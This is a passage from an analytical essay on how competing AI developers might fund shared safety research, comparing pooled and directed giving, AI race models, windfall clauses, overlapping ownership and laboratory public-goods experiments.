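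Whether the ring or the pool takes less effort to support depends on how the designer can raise concern. Suppose five developers start out selfish, with fixed weights and a multiplier of 3. In the ring, each must come to value a unit for its neighbour a third as much as a unit for itself. In the pool, its valuations of the four rivals must add up to two thirds, or a sixth each if they are equal. If the designer has to build each relationship separately, with effort proportional to its strength, the ring takes half as much effort as the pool. If an appeal raises concern for all four rivals at once, with effort proportional to the increase, the pool takes half as much effort as the ring.

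The best plan is easy to compute if the designer can carry out each action to any degree. If actions are all-or-nothing, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but a case with five companies is small enough to solve. The more serious difficulty is that the designer must already know how much everyone cares about everyone else, as in Grech's ring.

### Several smaller pools

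For large groups, Grech also suggests replacing a single pool with several separate ones, like the "climate clubs" that the economist William Nordhaus proposed for countries. He doesn't work out the thresholds, but they follow from the same formula. A developer that cares only about the companies in its own pool of *s* members gives when its own weight is below $p/s$. With a multiplier of $p = 3$, ten developers in a single pool give if their own weights are below 0.3. Splitting them into two pools of five raises that threshold to 0.6.

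Splitting the pool helps even if developers care equally about all nine rivals. Five of those rivals are then in the other pool, so concern for them no longer encourages giving. But each developer gets back 0.6 of each unit it gives instead of 0.3, which more than makes up for that. The threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

Small pools suit clusters of companies that care about one another, while a ring is better when each company cares only about the next. If a designer cut a ring of ten such companies into two pools of five, the last company in each pool would care about nobody else in it and would keep its unit.

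The argument, taken further, seems to make concern unnecessary. Five developers could split into a pair and a trio, neither larger than the multiplier. Each member of the pair would get back 1.5 for every unit they gave, and each member of the trio would break even, so the slightest concern for the others would lead all five to give in full. The total would be 15, with less concern than either the ring or the single pool requires.

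This depends on the multiplier staying at 3 in a pool of two. That may be reasonable if the money buys separate work for each member, such as a security test of its own models, because a smaller pool can then buy more for each member. It is wrong for research that everyone can use. A paper worth 0.6 to each of five developers is worth only 1.2 to a pair, and each member still gets back only 0.6 of the unit it contributes. To keep the pools separate, the pair would have to withhold the paper from the other three, who would lose a total of 1.8.

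## Rivalry between developers

Companies that compete for customers, staff and investors may prefer each other to do badly. Let $v$ be the weight a developer puts on each rival's material payoff when it puts a weight of one on its own:

$$u_i = x_i + v\sum_{k\neq i}x_k .$$

$v$ is positive when a developer cares about another's payoff, zero when it is purely self-interested, and negative when it is hostile. It is a net figure, since a company may want a rival's models to be secure and still resent the rival's growth.

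A developer pays into the pool if $v$ is at least its net cost per unit divided by its rivals' total gain:

$$v\;\ge\;\frac{1-p/n}{(n-1)\,p/n}\;=\;\frac{n/p-1}{n-1},$$

which gives the familiar 1/6 in the running example. A direct gift to a rival needs $v\ge 1/p$, or 1/3. A developer whose $v$ is zero or negative funds neither, as long as its own return from the pool, $r=p/n$, is below 1.

Hostility can also stop a developer from funding research that it would otherwise fund for its own benefit. The large developer that captures 40 percent of the benefit gains 0.2 on each unit it spends, while its rivals gain 1.8 between them. With a $v$ of −0.12, it counts its rivals' gain as a loss of 0.216, which exceeds its own gain, so it doesn't fund the research.

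A developer that wants most of its rivals to do worse can still gain by giving to one it favors. Suppose company A values a unit for B at 0.4 of its own and a unit for each of the other three at −0.2. These weights add up to −0.2, and the pool needs a sum of at least 2/3, so A pays nothing into it. But a unit given to B triples and is worth 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to A, so A gives B everything. If B feels the same way about A, each ends with 3. If the other three care about nobody, they keep their 1 each and the total is 9. The total would be 15 if all five gave everything, but with only the pool available, each would have kept its 1, for a total of 5.

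Grech's theorem doesn't cover hostile developers, because he assumes weights of at least zero. A negative weight in his Cobb-Douglas formula would also make a developer's utility grow without limit as its rival's payoff approached zero.

### Losing business to a rival

A company might refuse to help a rival because it dislikes the rival's success, or because that success would take away its customers. Losing customers changes the company's material payoffs. Dislike changes only how the company ranks the outcomes, so full giving still produces a total material payoff of 15 and is still the optimum. If $v$ were below −1/4 for all five developers, adding up their utilities would make zero giving look best, which is another reason to judge by material payoffs.

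Suppose companies A and B sell similar AI services, and each decides how much to sell. Before anything is sold, the price is 12 above the cost of supplying a unit, and it falls by 1 for every unit either company sells. If each maximises its own profit given what the other sells, both sell 4 units and earn 16. Now suppose research into cheaper safety monitoring lowers a company's cost per unit by 1.

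| Who can use the research | A's profit | B's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| B only | 13.4 | 21.8 | 35.2 |
| Both | 18.8 | 18.8 | 37.6 |

If A gives the result to B alone, A loses 2.6 in business, even if the research cost nothing. A would make that gift only if it valued B's profit at least 0.44 times as much as its own. If both companies get the result, each gains 2.8, because neither gets an advantage over the other. Contributors to a pool therefore avoid the loss that a directed gift would cause.

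Competition also gives companies a reason to keep research secret. If the research costs 4, either company would gain by doing it alone and keeping the result, whatever the other did. But if both do that, each ends with 14.8, less than the 16 it had before. If they signed a contract to do the research once and split the cost, each would end with 16.8. They would have to sign it before doing the research, because a company that already had the result to itself would lose 3 by publishing it.

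Rivalry can also change the optimal amount of giving. Suppose B is a weaker company whose costs are 4 higher than A's, so that A earns 28.4 and B earns 1.8. A gift that costs A nothing and lowers B's costs by 1 raises B's profit to 4 but reduces A's to 25. Their combined profit falls from 30.2 to 29, so A should not help if the goal is to maximize that total. But the added competition lowers the price, and customers gain about 2.3, which is more than the companies lose.

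### Why market competition has an infinite selfishness level

Economists call the market in this example Cournot competition. In Bertrand competition, companies choose prices instead of quantities, and all customers buy from the one that charges less. Apt and Schäfer prove that both have an infinite selfishness level, meaning that no finite α makes the best joint outcome a Nash equilibrium.

The companies' best joint outcome is the one with the highest total profit, which is what a single monopolist would choose. With the original costs, A and B would reach it by selling 3 units each and earning 18 each. If A then sold one more unit, it would gain 2 and total profit would fall by 1. If it sold only a tenth of a unit more, it would gain 0.29 and the total would fall by 0.01. For a hundredth of a unit, A's gain is about 300 times the group's loss, and the ratio rises without limit as the extra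 amount shrinks. In the pool, the ratio is 0.2 however much a developer withholds.

Bertrand competition is even harsher. If both companies charge the monopoly price, either can undercut the other by a cent, take the whole market and nearly double its profit, while their combined profit hardly changes.

An infinite selfishness level does not mean that concern has no effect. In the Cournot example, modest concern brings the companies most of the way to the optimum:

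| Concern (α) | Units the two companies sell | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 33.5 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 35.3 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 35.98 |
| Monopoly | 6 | 36 |

In the Bertrand example, the companies' concern for each other doesn't affect the price unless each values the other's profit as much as its own. At any finite α, undercutting is still worthwhile, so the price stays at cost.

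The result is also little help in judging whether competitors can share research. It arises because the group's total payoff is nearly flat around its maximum, so a small selfish move barely reduces it. A research fund with smoothly diminishing returns has the same feature, and there too developers fund every worthwhile project only if each gives everyone's payoffs equal weight, which means an infinite α. A finite α is enough in the linear pool because the optimum is for developers to give as much as they can. Companies might therefore compete fiercely on price and still fund research together, or fail to fund it even though they sell in separate markets.

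Customers benefit from A and B's failure to reach the joint optimum. The concern for each other's payoffs that leads A and B to contribute more to a research pool would also lead them to sell less and charge more, which is one reason antitrust authorities may distrust close cooperation between rivals.

### Enmity in AI races

Market models usually allow several companies to earn a profit, but in many models of AI development, most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, describe teams that race to build the first very powerful AI and may skimp on safety to win. They find that more teams, more enmity between them and more information can increase the danger.

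*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model. Each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. Winning safely is worth 1, and seeing another firm win safely is worth $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. An enmity of 0.4 means a firm considers a rival's safe win 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

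Suppose the firms know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next firm by Δ. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake it only by accepting a safety level below $s-\Delta$. Winning that way is worth at most $s-\Delta$ to the follower, and losing is worth $(1-e)s$. The follower is therefore content to lose if

$$s\le\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader chooses the highest safety that satisfies this condition, or full safety if Δ is at least $e$. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

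Bova and colleagues give a formula for the average risk when capabilities are random. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it gives these figures:

| Enmity | Risk of disaster with two firms | Risk of disaster with five firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 45% |

If a loser earns nothing, a self-interested firm is indifferent between losing and a disaster, so its enmity is exactly 1 even if it feels no hostility toward its rivals. If it valued the winner's prize at a fraction $v$ of its own, its enmity would be $1-v$. Enmity can also be low for material reasons, such as a profitable second place. The parameter therefore combines a firm's feelings about a rival with the business it would lose to that rival. It leaves out firms that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

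This model can represent shared safety research as a reduction in the speed developers give up to be safe. The average risk depends only on the ratio of enmity to the range of capabilities, where that range is measured relative to the speed lost to full safety. Halving this loss for every developer therefore reduces the risk exactly as much as halving enmity. With five firms and an enmity of 1, either change cuts the risk from 83 to 67 percent.

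A directed gift can do harm, though. Return to the leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, and suppose a new tool halves the speed that a firm gives up for each degree of safety. The same condition, adjusted for the tool, gives:

| Who gets the tool | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0.5 | 50% |
| The follower only | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| The leader only | 1 | 0% |
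| Both | 1 | 0% |

If only the follower has the tool, it can overtake the leader with less risk, so the leader must cut safety to stay ahead. This result assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If a trailing company's models are dangerous too, making them safer has a benefit that the table leaves out.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, reach a related conclusion about subsidised computing power, which a firm can use for either performance or safety. When better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, a subsidy that brings competitors closer together encourages them to neglect safety. A donor can make a disaster as unlikely as it wants by giving one firm a large enough subsidy, because that firm can then win while still being careful. But a small subsidy to a slightly more careful firm can make a disaster more likely.

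Some experimental evidence supports the idea that developers who are behind are the most tempted to cut corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. They also responded to their opponent's earlier actions, and the paper concludes that attitudes to risk alone do not explain their choices.

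### A pledge to give away the winnings

The windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would commit AI companies to donating a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues add it to the race. The winner gives away a share τ of its prize, and firms regard a unit spent on those causes as better than a disaster but perhaps worse than a unit for themselves. They measure this shortfall by a "donation enmity", $e_{wc}$. The pledge multiplies effective enmity by

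$$\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau e_{wc}}.$$

Suppose enmity is 0.9, donation enmity is 0.2, and each firm pledges half the prize. Effective enmity falls to 0.5. A leader that is 0.25 ahead can then raise its safety from 0.28 to 0.5. The prize is worth 10 percent less to the winner, but somebody is much more likely to survive to collect it. With five firms and capabilities spread as before, each firm's expected payoff more than triples, from about 0.05 to 0.18.

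This can work even if firms don't care about their rivals. A firm only has to value the chosen causes, because it then gets something from the prize if it loses. Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only when every competitor has signed, so no firm binds itself alone. They find that firms gain from joining in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. The main doubt is whether the winner would pay, because a company with profits that large might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

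### When self-interested firms slow down together

Firms in the Armstrong model choose their level of safety once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously and respond to each other. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm moves beyond it, both face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks as its rival's grows. Neither firm cares about the other or about harm to anyone else.

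Let $a$ be the rate at which profit rises with a firm's own capability, $b$ the rate at which it falls with the rival's, and $q$ the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single hazard rate and find two cutoffs for it when strategies depend only on the current state of the race:

- Below $(1-q)(a-b)$, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
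- Between $(1-q)(a-b)$ and $(1-q)a$, both racing and pacing (keeping to the safety threshold) are equilibria.
- Above $(1-q)a$, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With $a=2$, $b=1$ and $q=0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and, as in their illustration, firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. Two firms that start level at the safety threshold are each worth 0.40 per unit of current profit if they pace together and 0.34 if they race. But if a rival will race regardless, a firm with a small lead does slightly worse by slowing down until the rival catches up. Racing can therefore persist even though both firms would prefer to pace together.

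Surprisingly, losing business to a rival can make restraint easier in these formulas. A higher $b$ lowers the cutoff for pacing, at least when the hazard is constant beyond the threshold. When two firms race side by side, each firm's progress takes away some of the other's profit, so both have less to gain from racing.

Faster safety research also helps. With a constant hazard of 0.6 and the same $a$ and $b$, only racing is an equilibrium at $q=0.3$. At $q=0.5$ the firms can sustain either racing or pacing, and at $q=0.75$ unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety research as given and don't ask who pays for it, but their result suggests that a research fund might help partly by making it easier for competitors to wait.

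Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm that develops a model internally can build up a lead before its rival sees the model and responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing may then continue only if the delay before the rival sees the model is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* gives some hope that fear of a disaster will restrain competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model of the race to artificial general intelligence, players may deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. Much depends on whether one company's restraint lowers the risk. If a rival would deploy the same dangerous system anyway, waiting doesn't avoid the disaster, so a larger disaster gives a company no more reason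 to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most capable system, so the leader reduces the danger by slowing down.

Gan tries to separate rivalry from free riding. Each of the three laboratories in his model goes too fast, partly because it bears only a share of the danger it adds (free riding) and partly because finishing early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize (rivalry). They finish in 18 months when racing and in 69 under a common rule that serves their joint interest. If racing carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, removing rivalry before free riding closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, rivalry accounts for 65 percent of the gap. These figures partly reflect an assumption, because Gan sets the strength of the rivalry so that the laboratories choose the research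 effort he assumed at the start.

Gan calculates that raising every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the risk only from 75 to about 54 percent, while the common rule on capability research lowers it to about 4 percent. Publishing all capability findings immediately would slow the laboratories just as much as the rule, since none could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

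### Why a company would care about a rival

Shared ownership is the most concrete reason for a developer to care about a rival's payoff. An investor that owns parts of two competitors loses when one profits at the other's expense. Suppose funds that own 30 percent of A also own 30 percent of B, and A's other shareholders own none of B. If A's managers weigh their owners' interests in proportion to their shares, they will value a dollar of B's profit at 0.3 of a dollar of A's. In the running example, a $v$ of 0.3 towards every rival would fill the pool but wouldn't quite support a gift to a single rival.

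Economists have tried to measure how much weight a firm puts on other firms' profits. *Free entry* (2024) presents estimates for the United States, based on institutional investors' filings, that are relative to a weight of one on the firm's own profit. It reports that overlapping ownership has grown over nearly 40 years. It is harder to establish how much managers take their shareholders' other investments into account.

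López and Vives (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, study companies that compete as A and B do and can invest in research that lowers costs. Some of the benefit spills over to rivals. They find, under a condition on the shape of demand, that the effect of more overlapping ownership depends on the size of the spillovers:

| Spillovers to rivals | Research | Output |
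|---|---|---|
| Small | Falls | Falls |
| Intermediate | Rises | Falls |
| Large | Rises | Rises |

Shared owners want less research when spillovers are small, because one company's research then mainly takes business from the others. They want more when spillovers are large, because they collect the benefits that a separate company would ignore. Published safety research has very large spillovers, so it seems closest to the second case, although López and Vives model research that cuts costs, not research that prevents accidents.

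AI developers also have direct stakes in one another. Google, which builds its own models, invested in Anthropic in 2023. Such a stake gives only the investor a financial reason to care about the other developer's payoff, and it would have to be large to justify a gift on financial grounds alone.

Founders' stated aims could matter too. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This is a promise of directed giving, but it depends on OpenAI's own judgement of the rival. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to pace frontier development, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. These statements are weak evidence of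 concern for competitors, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model purely selfish firms would also want everyone to slow down.

Fear of a shared disaster is self-interest, even when it leads a company to help a rival. Suppose A pays for a security test of B's models, and each unit spent brings B 3 and also reduces A's own expected losses from an accident at B by $f$. A pays if

$$f+3v\ge 1.$$

If $f$ is 1.1, A will pay even if it is indifferent to B or slightly dislikes B. If $f$ is 0.5, A needs a $v$ of only 1/6 instead of 1/3. In the pool, fear likewise raises a developer's own return $r$ and does not change $v$.

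An outsider could try to tell whether a company is acting from fear or from concern for a rival by looking at what it is willing to fund. A company acting from fear would help the rival prevent accidents that could spread or lead to regulation of the whole industry. It would have no reason to pay for work that made the rival's products more reliable but left its own risks unchanged. A company that cared enough about the rival might pay for both kinds of work.

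## What experiments on pools and directed giving found

Economists and sociologists have tested pools and rings in laboratories on paid volunteers, most of them students. The experimenter sets the multiplier and decides who can give to whom, which makes it easier to work out why people give than it is in a real industry.

### A ring against a pool

Yamagishi and Cook (1993) ran the closest test of the two mechanisms in *Generalized exchange and social dilemmas*. Groups of four either paid into a common pool, which the experimenters increased and returned in equal shares, or passed resources around a ring in which each person gave to one other. People cooperated more in the ring. More trusting people cooperated more under both arrangements, and trust made a bigger difference in the ring. This fits the greater risk of giving in the ring, where someone who gives can end up with nothing.

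The result doesn't confirm Grech's thresholds, though. Buchan, Croson and Dawes (2002), in *Swift Neighbors and Persistent Strangers*, point out that everyone in Yamagishi and Cook's ring faced something like an assurance game, in which a player does best by cooperating if the others are sure to cooperate too. In Grech's ring, a self-interested player never gains by giving. Repeated play could explain the difference, because when one player stops giving, the next may stop too, and so on around the ring until the first player loses out. People might therefore have given because they trusted the others to keep giving, even if they didn't care about the others' payoffs.

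*Self-Governance in Generalized Exchange* (2021) describes a later experiment in Vienna with a simpler comparison. In each of 16 rounds, each of four players chose between keeping 3 units and giving them up to create 10 units for others. In the pool, the other three players shared the 10 units equally, while in the ring, the next player got all of them. Givers got no share of their own gift in either case, so in Grech's terms this pool was a ring of reach 3. The experimenter reshuffled the ring every round, and players didn't know who their neighbors were.

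Cooperation in the pool fell from above 70 percent at the start to below 40 percent by the end, while in the ring it stayed at roughly 60 to 70 percent. The pool figures come from only six groups, compared with eighteen for the ring, because the experiment was mainly about punishment in rings.

Concern for others doesn't explain the gap. A player who values a unit for anyone else at a fixed 0.3 or more of a unit for themselves should give under either arrangement. Players also couldn't favour their neighbour, because they didn't know who it was.

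What players could see may explain more. In the pool they saw what all three others had done, and in the ring they saw only what their own donor had done. If everyone in the ring simply copied their donor, exactly one player would copy each decision, so the number of givers would never change. If people in the pool gave only when everyone else had given in the last round, one player keeping their money once would end all giving two rounds later. This would produce steady giving in the ring and declining giving in the pool, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

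Cooperation in the pool rose almost to 100 percent when each player could, for free, take 2 units from anyone in a position to give to them. Free punishment had no effect in the ring. A player who kept their 3 units lost about 5 units on average to punishment in the pool, where three people could punish them, but only about 1 in the ring, where one person could. When punishing cost the punisher 1 unit, it made no significant difference in either the pool or the ring.

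### How much people care about strangers

When an experimenter raises the per-person return in a pool, giving costs the giver less and benefits everyone else more, so it is hard to tell which change people respond to. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, varied the two separately. Each of 32 students decided ten times how many of 25 tokens to give. A token was worth 5 cents to a student who kept it. A token given away returned 2 or 4 cents to the giver and between 2 and 12 cents to each other member of a group of two or four. The students didn't learn one another's choices while deciding, so they couldn't respond to them.

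The students' own cost had the largest effect on how much they gave. They also tended to give more when each recipient got more and when more people benefited. Someone who gave only for the warm glow would have no reason to do this.

Goeree and colleagues then fitted a model in which people usually choose what they value most but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the options are close in value to them. On average, the students valued a dollar for another person at about 10 cents of their own. This value, called $v$ in the discussion of rivalry, is below both the 1/6 needed for the five-developer pool and the 1/3 needed for a direct gift. A Cobb-Douglas version of the model gave an own weight of 0.87, which is also too high for either the pool (0.6) or a ring of developers who care only about their neighbours (0.75). Warm glow alone fitted the choices less well than concern alone, and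 adding it to concern made no significant difference.

The students' estimated concern ranged from about −0.5 to 0.45, although only one of the negative estimates was statistically significant. Twelve of the 32 estimates were above 1/6, and five were clearly above 1/3. If five people drawn from this group had fixed weights and played the running example, the total would average about 8.8 in the pool and 6.6 in the ring, compared with 5 if nobody gave and 15 if everybody did. The total is higher in the pool because the students were strangers with no reason to favor any particular person.

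The experiment also gives some evidence on how concern changes with the number of recipients. In three pairs of decisions, giving a token cost the giver the same and produced the same total for others, but the money went to one person in one decision and to three people in the other.

| Cost to the giver and total for others, per token | Tokens given when one person benefits | Tokens given when three people share the benefit |
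|---|---|---|
| Costs 3 cents, brings 6 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| Costs 1 cent, brings 6 | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| Costs 1 cent, brings 12 | 14.5 | 10.6 |

Someone who cared equally about each person, however many there were, would give the same amount in both columns. The students seem to have cared less about each recipient when there were more. But their total concern wasn't fixed, because giving usually rose when more people each received the same benefit. Actual concern is probably somewhere between the two cases considered for the pool, constant concern for each rival and a fixed total divided among them. The pattern slightly favours directed gifts, since the students gave more when a unit helped one recipient than when it was spread over three.

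Dislike of inequality explained people's choices poorly in this experiment. When Goeree and colleagues fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula, they found that people wanted others to earn more even when the others were already ahead. They suggest that inequality may matter more in bargaining, where people decide how to divide something.

### Larger groups and higher returns

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared pools of four and ten people. A higher per-person return led to less free riding. Larger groups did worse when the return fell as members joined, as it does when the multiplier stays fixed. When the return was held constant, groups of ten did no worse than groups of four and perhaps slightly better.

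To see whether this held for very large groups, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 experiments with 1,908 people in groups of up to 100. Because most laboratories can't hold 100 students, most of these experiments ran for several weeks. The students logged on once in each of ten rounds, which lasted several days each, and earned extra credit towards their course grade instead of cash. Anyone who missed a round counted as having given nothing. Even so, groups of 40 and 100 funded the public good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10. According to *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, this advantage appeared at a per-person return of 0.3 but not at 0.75.

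That is roughly what one would expect if people care a little about each member of the group. The table shows the $v$ that someone with fixed weights needs in order to give:

| Group size | Concern needed at a return of 0.3 | Concern needed at a return of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

At a return of 0.3, hardly anyone in Goeree and colleagues' experiment cared enough to give in a group of four, but most cared enough to give in a group of 40. At 0.75, most already cared enough to give in a group of four, so adding members could change little. If people instead had a fixed amount of concern to divide among the other members, group size would make no difference at either return.

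These results are encouraging for published research, but less so for a fund that pays for separate work at each company, because the return per developer falls as members join. There are few leading AI developers, so the relevant results are those for small groups, which are mixed. Isaac and Walker found no reliable difference between groups of four and ten, but *Cooperation in Small Groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013) found that groups of eight cooperated more than groups of four when the per-person return was low.

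### Whether giving jumps at a threshold

Grech's theorem and the fixed-weight formula both predict all-or-nothing giving when everyone is on the same side of the threshold. The ten decisions in Goeree and colleagues' experiment allow a rough check of this, because each implies a minimum level of concern at which giving is worthwhile. The last column counts the students whose estimated concern was above that level.

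| Concern needed to give | Average share of tokens given | Students above that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 57% | 69% |
| 0.08 | 42% and 58% | 66% |
| 0.17 | 42%, 43% and 47% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 50% | about 25% |
| 0.50 | 20%, 27% and 31% | 0% |

If all the students had valued others' money at exactly 0.10, they would have given everything in the first three decisions and nothing in the other seven. Giving actually fell much more gradually. Differences between students explain part of this, since fewer of them would give as the required concern for others rises. But these differences can't explain why students gave 20 to 31 percent when nobody's estimated concern was high enough. The median student also gave between 5 and 17 of their 25 tokens in every decision, so the averages don't come from a mixture of students who gave everything and students who gave nothing.

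People do move towards giving nothing with practice. *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory*, by Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund, presents data on 40 people who each had $8 a round to keep or put into a pool shared by four people. The money in the pool was doubled and divided equally among the four. They played 11 rounds, with new partners each time. The share who gave nothing rose from 20 percent in the first round to 70 percent in the last. The median gift was zero by the ninth round, but the average stayed above zero in every round.

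Some of the early giving was probably a mistake. Self-interested people give nothing to an ordinary pool, and nobody can give less, so every error looks like generosity. Several experimenters therefore changed the payoffs so that a self-interested player would give part of their money, as a developer might if research had diminishing returns. Menietti and colleagues found the results troubling because participants gave about half of their money on average whether the self-interested choice was 20, 25, 35 or 50 percent, and usually no more than a third chose that exact amount. When the payoffs were easier to read, people came much closer to the self-interested choice as they played more rounds. Some still seemed to care about others, but most choices were consistent with people maximizing their own earnings.

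The Cobb-Douglas formula fits experiments less well when players are unequal. In the unequal pool described earlier, it predicted that only the richest developer would give. *On a mechanism that improves efficiency and reduces inequality* (Falvey, Lane and Luckraz, 2022) reviews evidence of the opposite pattern. Most experiments find that total giving falls when some players start with much more money than others. In one, the rich gave a smaller share of their money than they did among equals, while the others gave the same share as before. The paper cites Buckley and Croson, who observe that models of altruism and of inequality aversion both fail to predict this. If companies behave the same way, a pool's largest members shouldn't be counted on to make up for what the smaller ones don't give.

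### Giving because others give

Falvey and colleagues report that people in pool experiments typically start by giving 40 to 60 percent of their money. By the last round they give an average of 15 to 25 percent, and about 70 percent of them give nothing.

A common explanation is conditional cooperation, which means giving if others give and stopping if they stop. Conditional cooperators start out hopeful, notice that some people give less than they do, and cut back. They may care about one another as much as before, but they now expect others to give less.

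This is a serious alternative to the theory of fixed weights, in which a player's choice doesn't depend on what others do, but less clearly an alternative to Cobb-Douglas concern. Under that second theory, developers with own weights just above the pool's threshold each want to give slightly less than the rest, so their contributions shrink to zero over several rounds. Someone watching only the totals could mistake them for disappointed conditional cooperators. But the same formula predicts that groups just below the threshold will climb to full giving, whereas contributions in experiments usually decline.

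Solimine and Boosey (2021), in *Resource Sharing on Endogenous Networks*, got closer to the cause by changing only what people knew. They put 184 students in groups of four, gave each of them 20 tokens a round, and let them choose how much to share and with whom. A shared token became 1.6 tokens, which the giver and the chosen recipients split equally. In the first 15 rounds, all the students saw only their own earnings. In the next 15, students in 28 of the 46 groups also saw how much each other member had given them.

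Those groups gave substantially more and were better at getting every member to share with somebody. The payoffs were the same as before, so the weight players put on other people's earnings doesn't explain the improvement. Players used the new information to give back to those who had given to them. Those who had received more in one round also tended to give more in the next, even to people who had given them nothing. Contributions still fell over time, about as fast as in the groups without the information.

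Reciprocity can't be the whole explanation either, because the students in Goeree and colleagues' experiment gave without seeing anyone else's choice. They might still have given more when they expected others to, but it seems more likely that people both care a little about others and respond to how others treat them. Publishing who has paid into a fund could therefore raise contributions from members who would not give out of concern for others alone, but it could also speed up the decline if the list shows that a large company has paid nothing.

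### When people choose who benefits

Unlike Grech's ring, Solimine and Boosey's experiment also let people choose their own recipients. When a player shared a token with one person, each received 0.8, so the giver lost 0.2 and the recipient gained 0.8. A player with fixed weights should do this if they value the recipient's money at least a quarter as much as their own. Sharing with two people requires an average weight of about 0.44, and sharing with all three, which is the ordinary pool, requires 0.5. A player who likes the others equally, but less than themselves, should therefore give to at most one of them. However, when players learned who had given to them, they shared with more people on average at first, partly because fewer players shared with nobody.

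The ring's advantage depends on people caring more about the person next in line, and none of these experiments tests that condition. An experiment by Buchan and colleagues comes closest. In four countries, they gave senders and responders an endowment of, say, $10 each, and tripled whatever a sender passed on. Depending on the version, the responder could then send money to the original sender, to another member of a group that the experimenters had created, or to a stranger. The last two versions had identical payoffs and differed only in whether people thought of themselves as a group.

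People sent and returned less money as social distance grew. Senders may have given partly because they expected something back, but responders gained nothing by returning money. So directed giving seems to depend on who receives it, and even a group created just for an experiment can make a difference. Whether an industry association could have the same effect among competing companies is much less certain.

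Such concern is also hard to measure. Many experimenters use the dictator game, in which one person divides money with another who has no say, but small changes to the rules can alter how much a rational person would give. Suppose someone has Cobb-Douglas utility with weights of 0.7 on their own money and 0.3 on another person's. If they have $10 and the other person has nothing, they give $3. But if everyone starts with $10 and can give some to the next person in a ring, and gifts are not multiplied, the same person gives nothing, because the recipient already has as much as they do.

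Grech and Nax (2020) show in *Rational altruism?* that rational people with the same preferences can behave this differently in the two most widely used versions of the dictator game. They conclude that some earlier findings, such as those about which social classes or nationalities are more generous, may be ambiguous. In their experiment, people did behave differently in the two versions, but full rationality did not satisfactorily explain what they did. Grech's theorem, published a year earlier, assumes fully rational players, so its thresholds are unlikely to predict how much people give, though they may still indicate which arrangement makes giving easier.

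### Letting members divide the fund

Other experiments combine a pool with directed giving. Each member pays into a common fund, sees what everyone has paid, and then proposes how to divide a share of the proceeds among the other members. Falvey and colleagues call this the Galbraith Mechanism, after the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who described a bank that once divided its bonuses this way.

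In a 2019 experiment with equal endowments, contributions averaged 80 percent over the whole game and 91.6 percent in the final round, when an ordinary pool would have been nearly empty. Most people rewarded the others roughly in proportion to what they had contributed. Falvey and colleagues repeated the experiment with unequal endowments. Under certain conditions, the mechanism again raised contributions above those in an equal-shares pool. In those cases, it also left incomes more equal.

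The mechanism works because it removes the reward for free riding. Suppose the five developers in the running example used it and rewarded one another in proportion to contributions. If four of them gave everything and the fifth kept its unit, the others would assign it nothing and it would end with 1, compared with 3.4 in the ordinary pool. If it gave its unit too, it would end with 3, so even a purely self-interested developer would contribute. The members need only be willing to divide the money fairly, which costs them nothing.

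That is a much weaker requirement than the concern for one another that either the pool or the ring requires. But it needs something members can divide, such as testing time, grants or computing power, which rules out published research. Rivals might also vote to deny a competitor its share, which students who had just met had little reason to do.

### From students to companies

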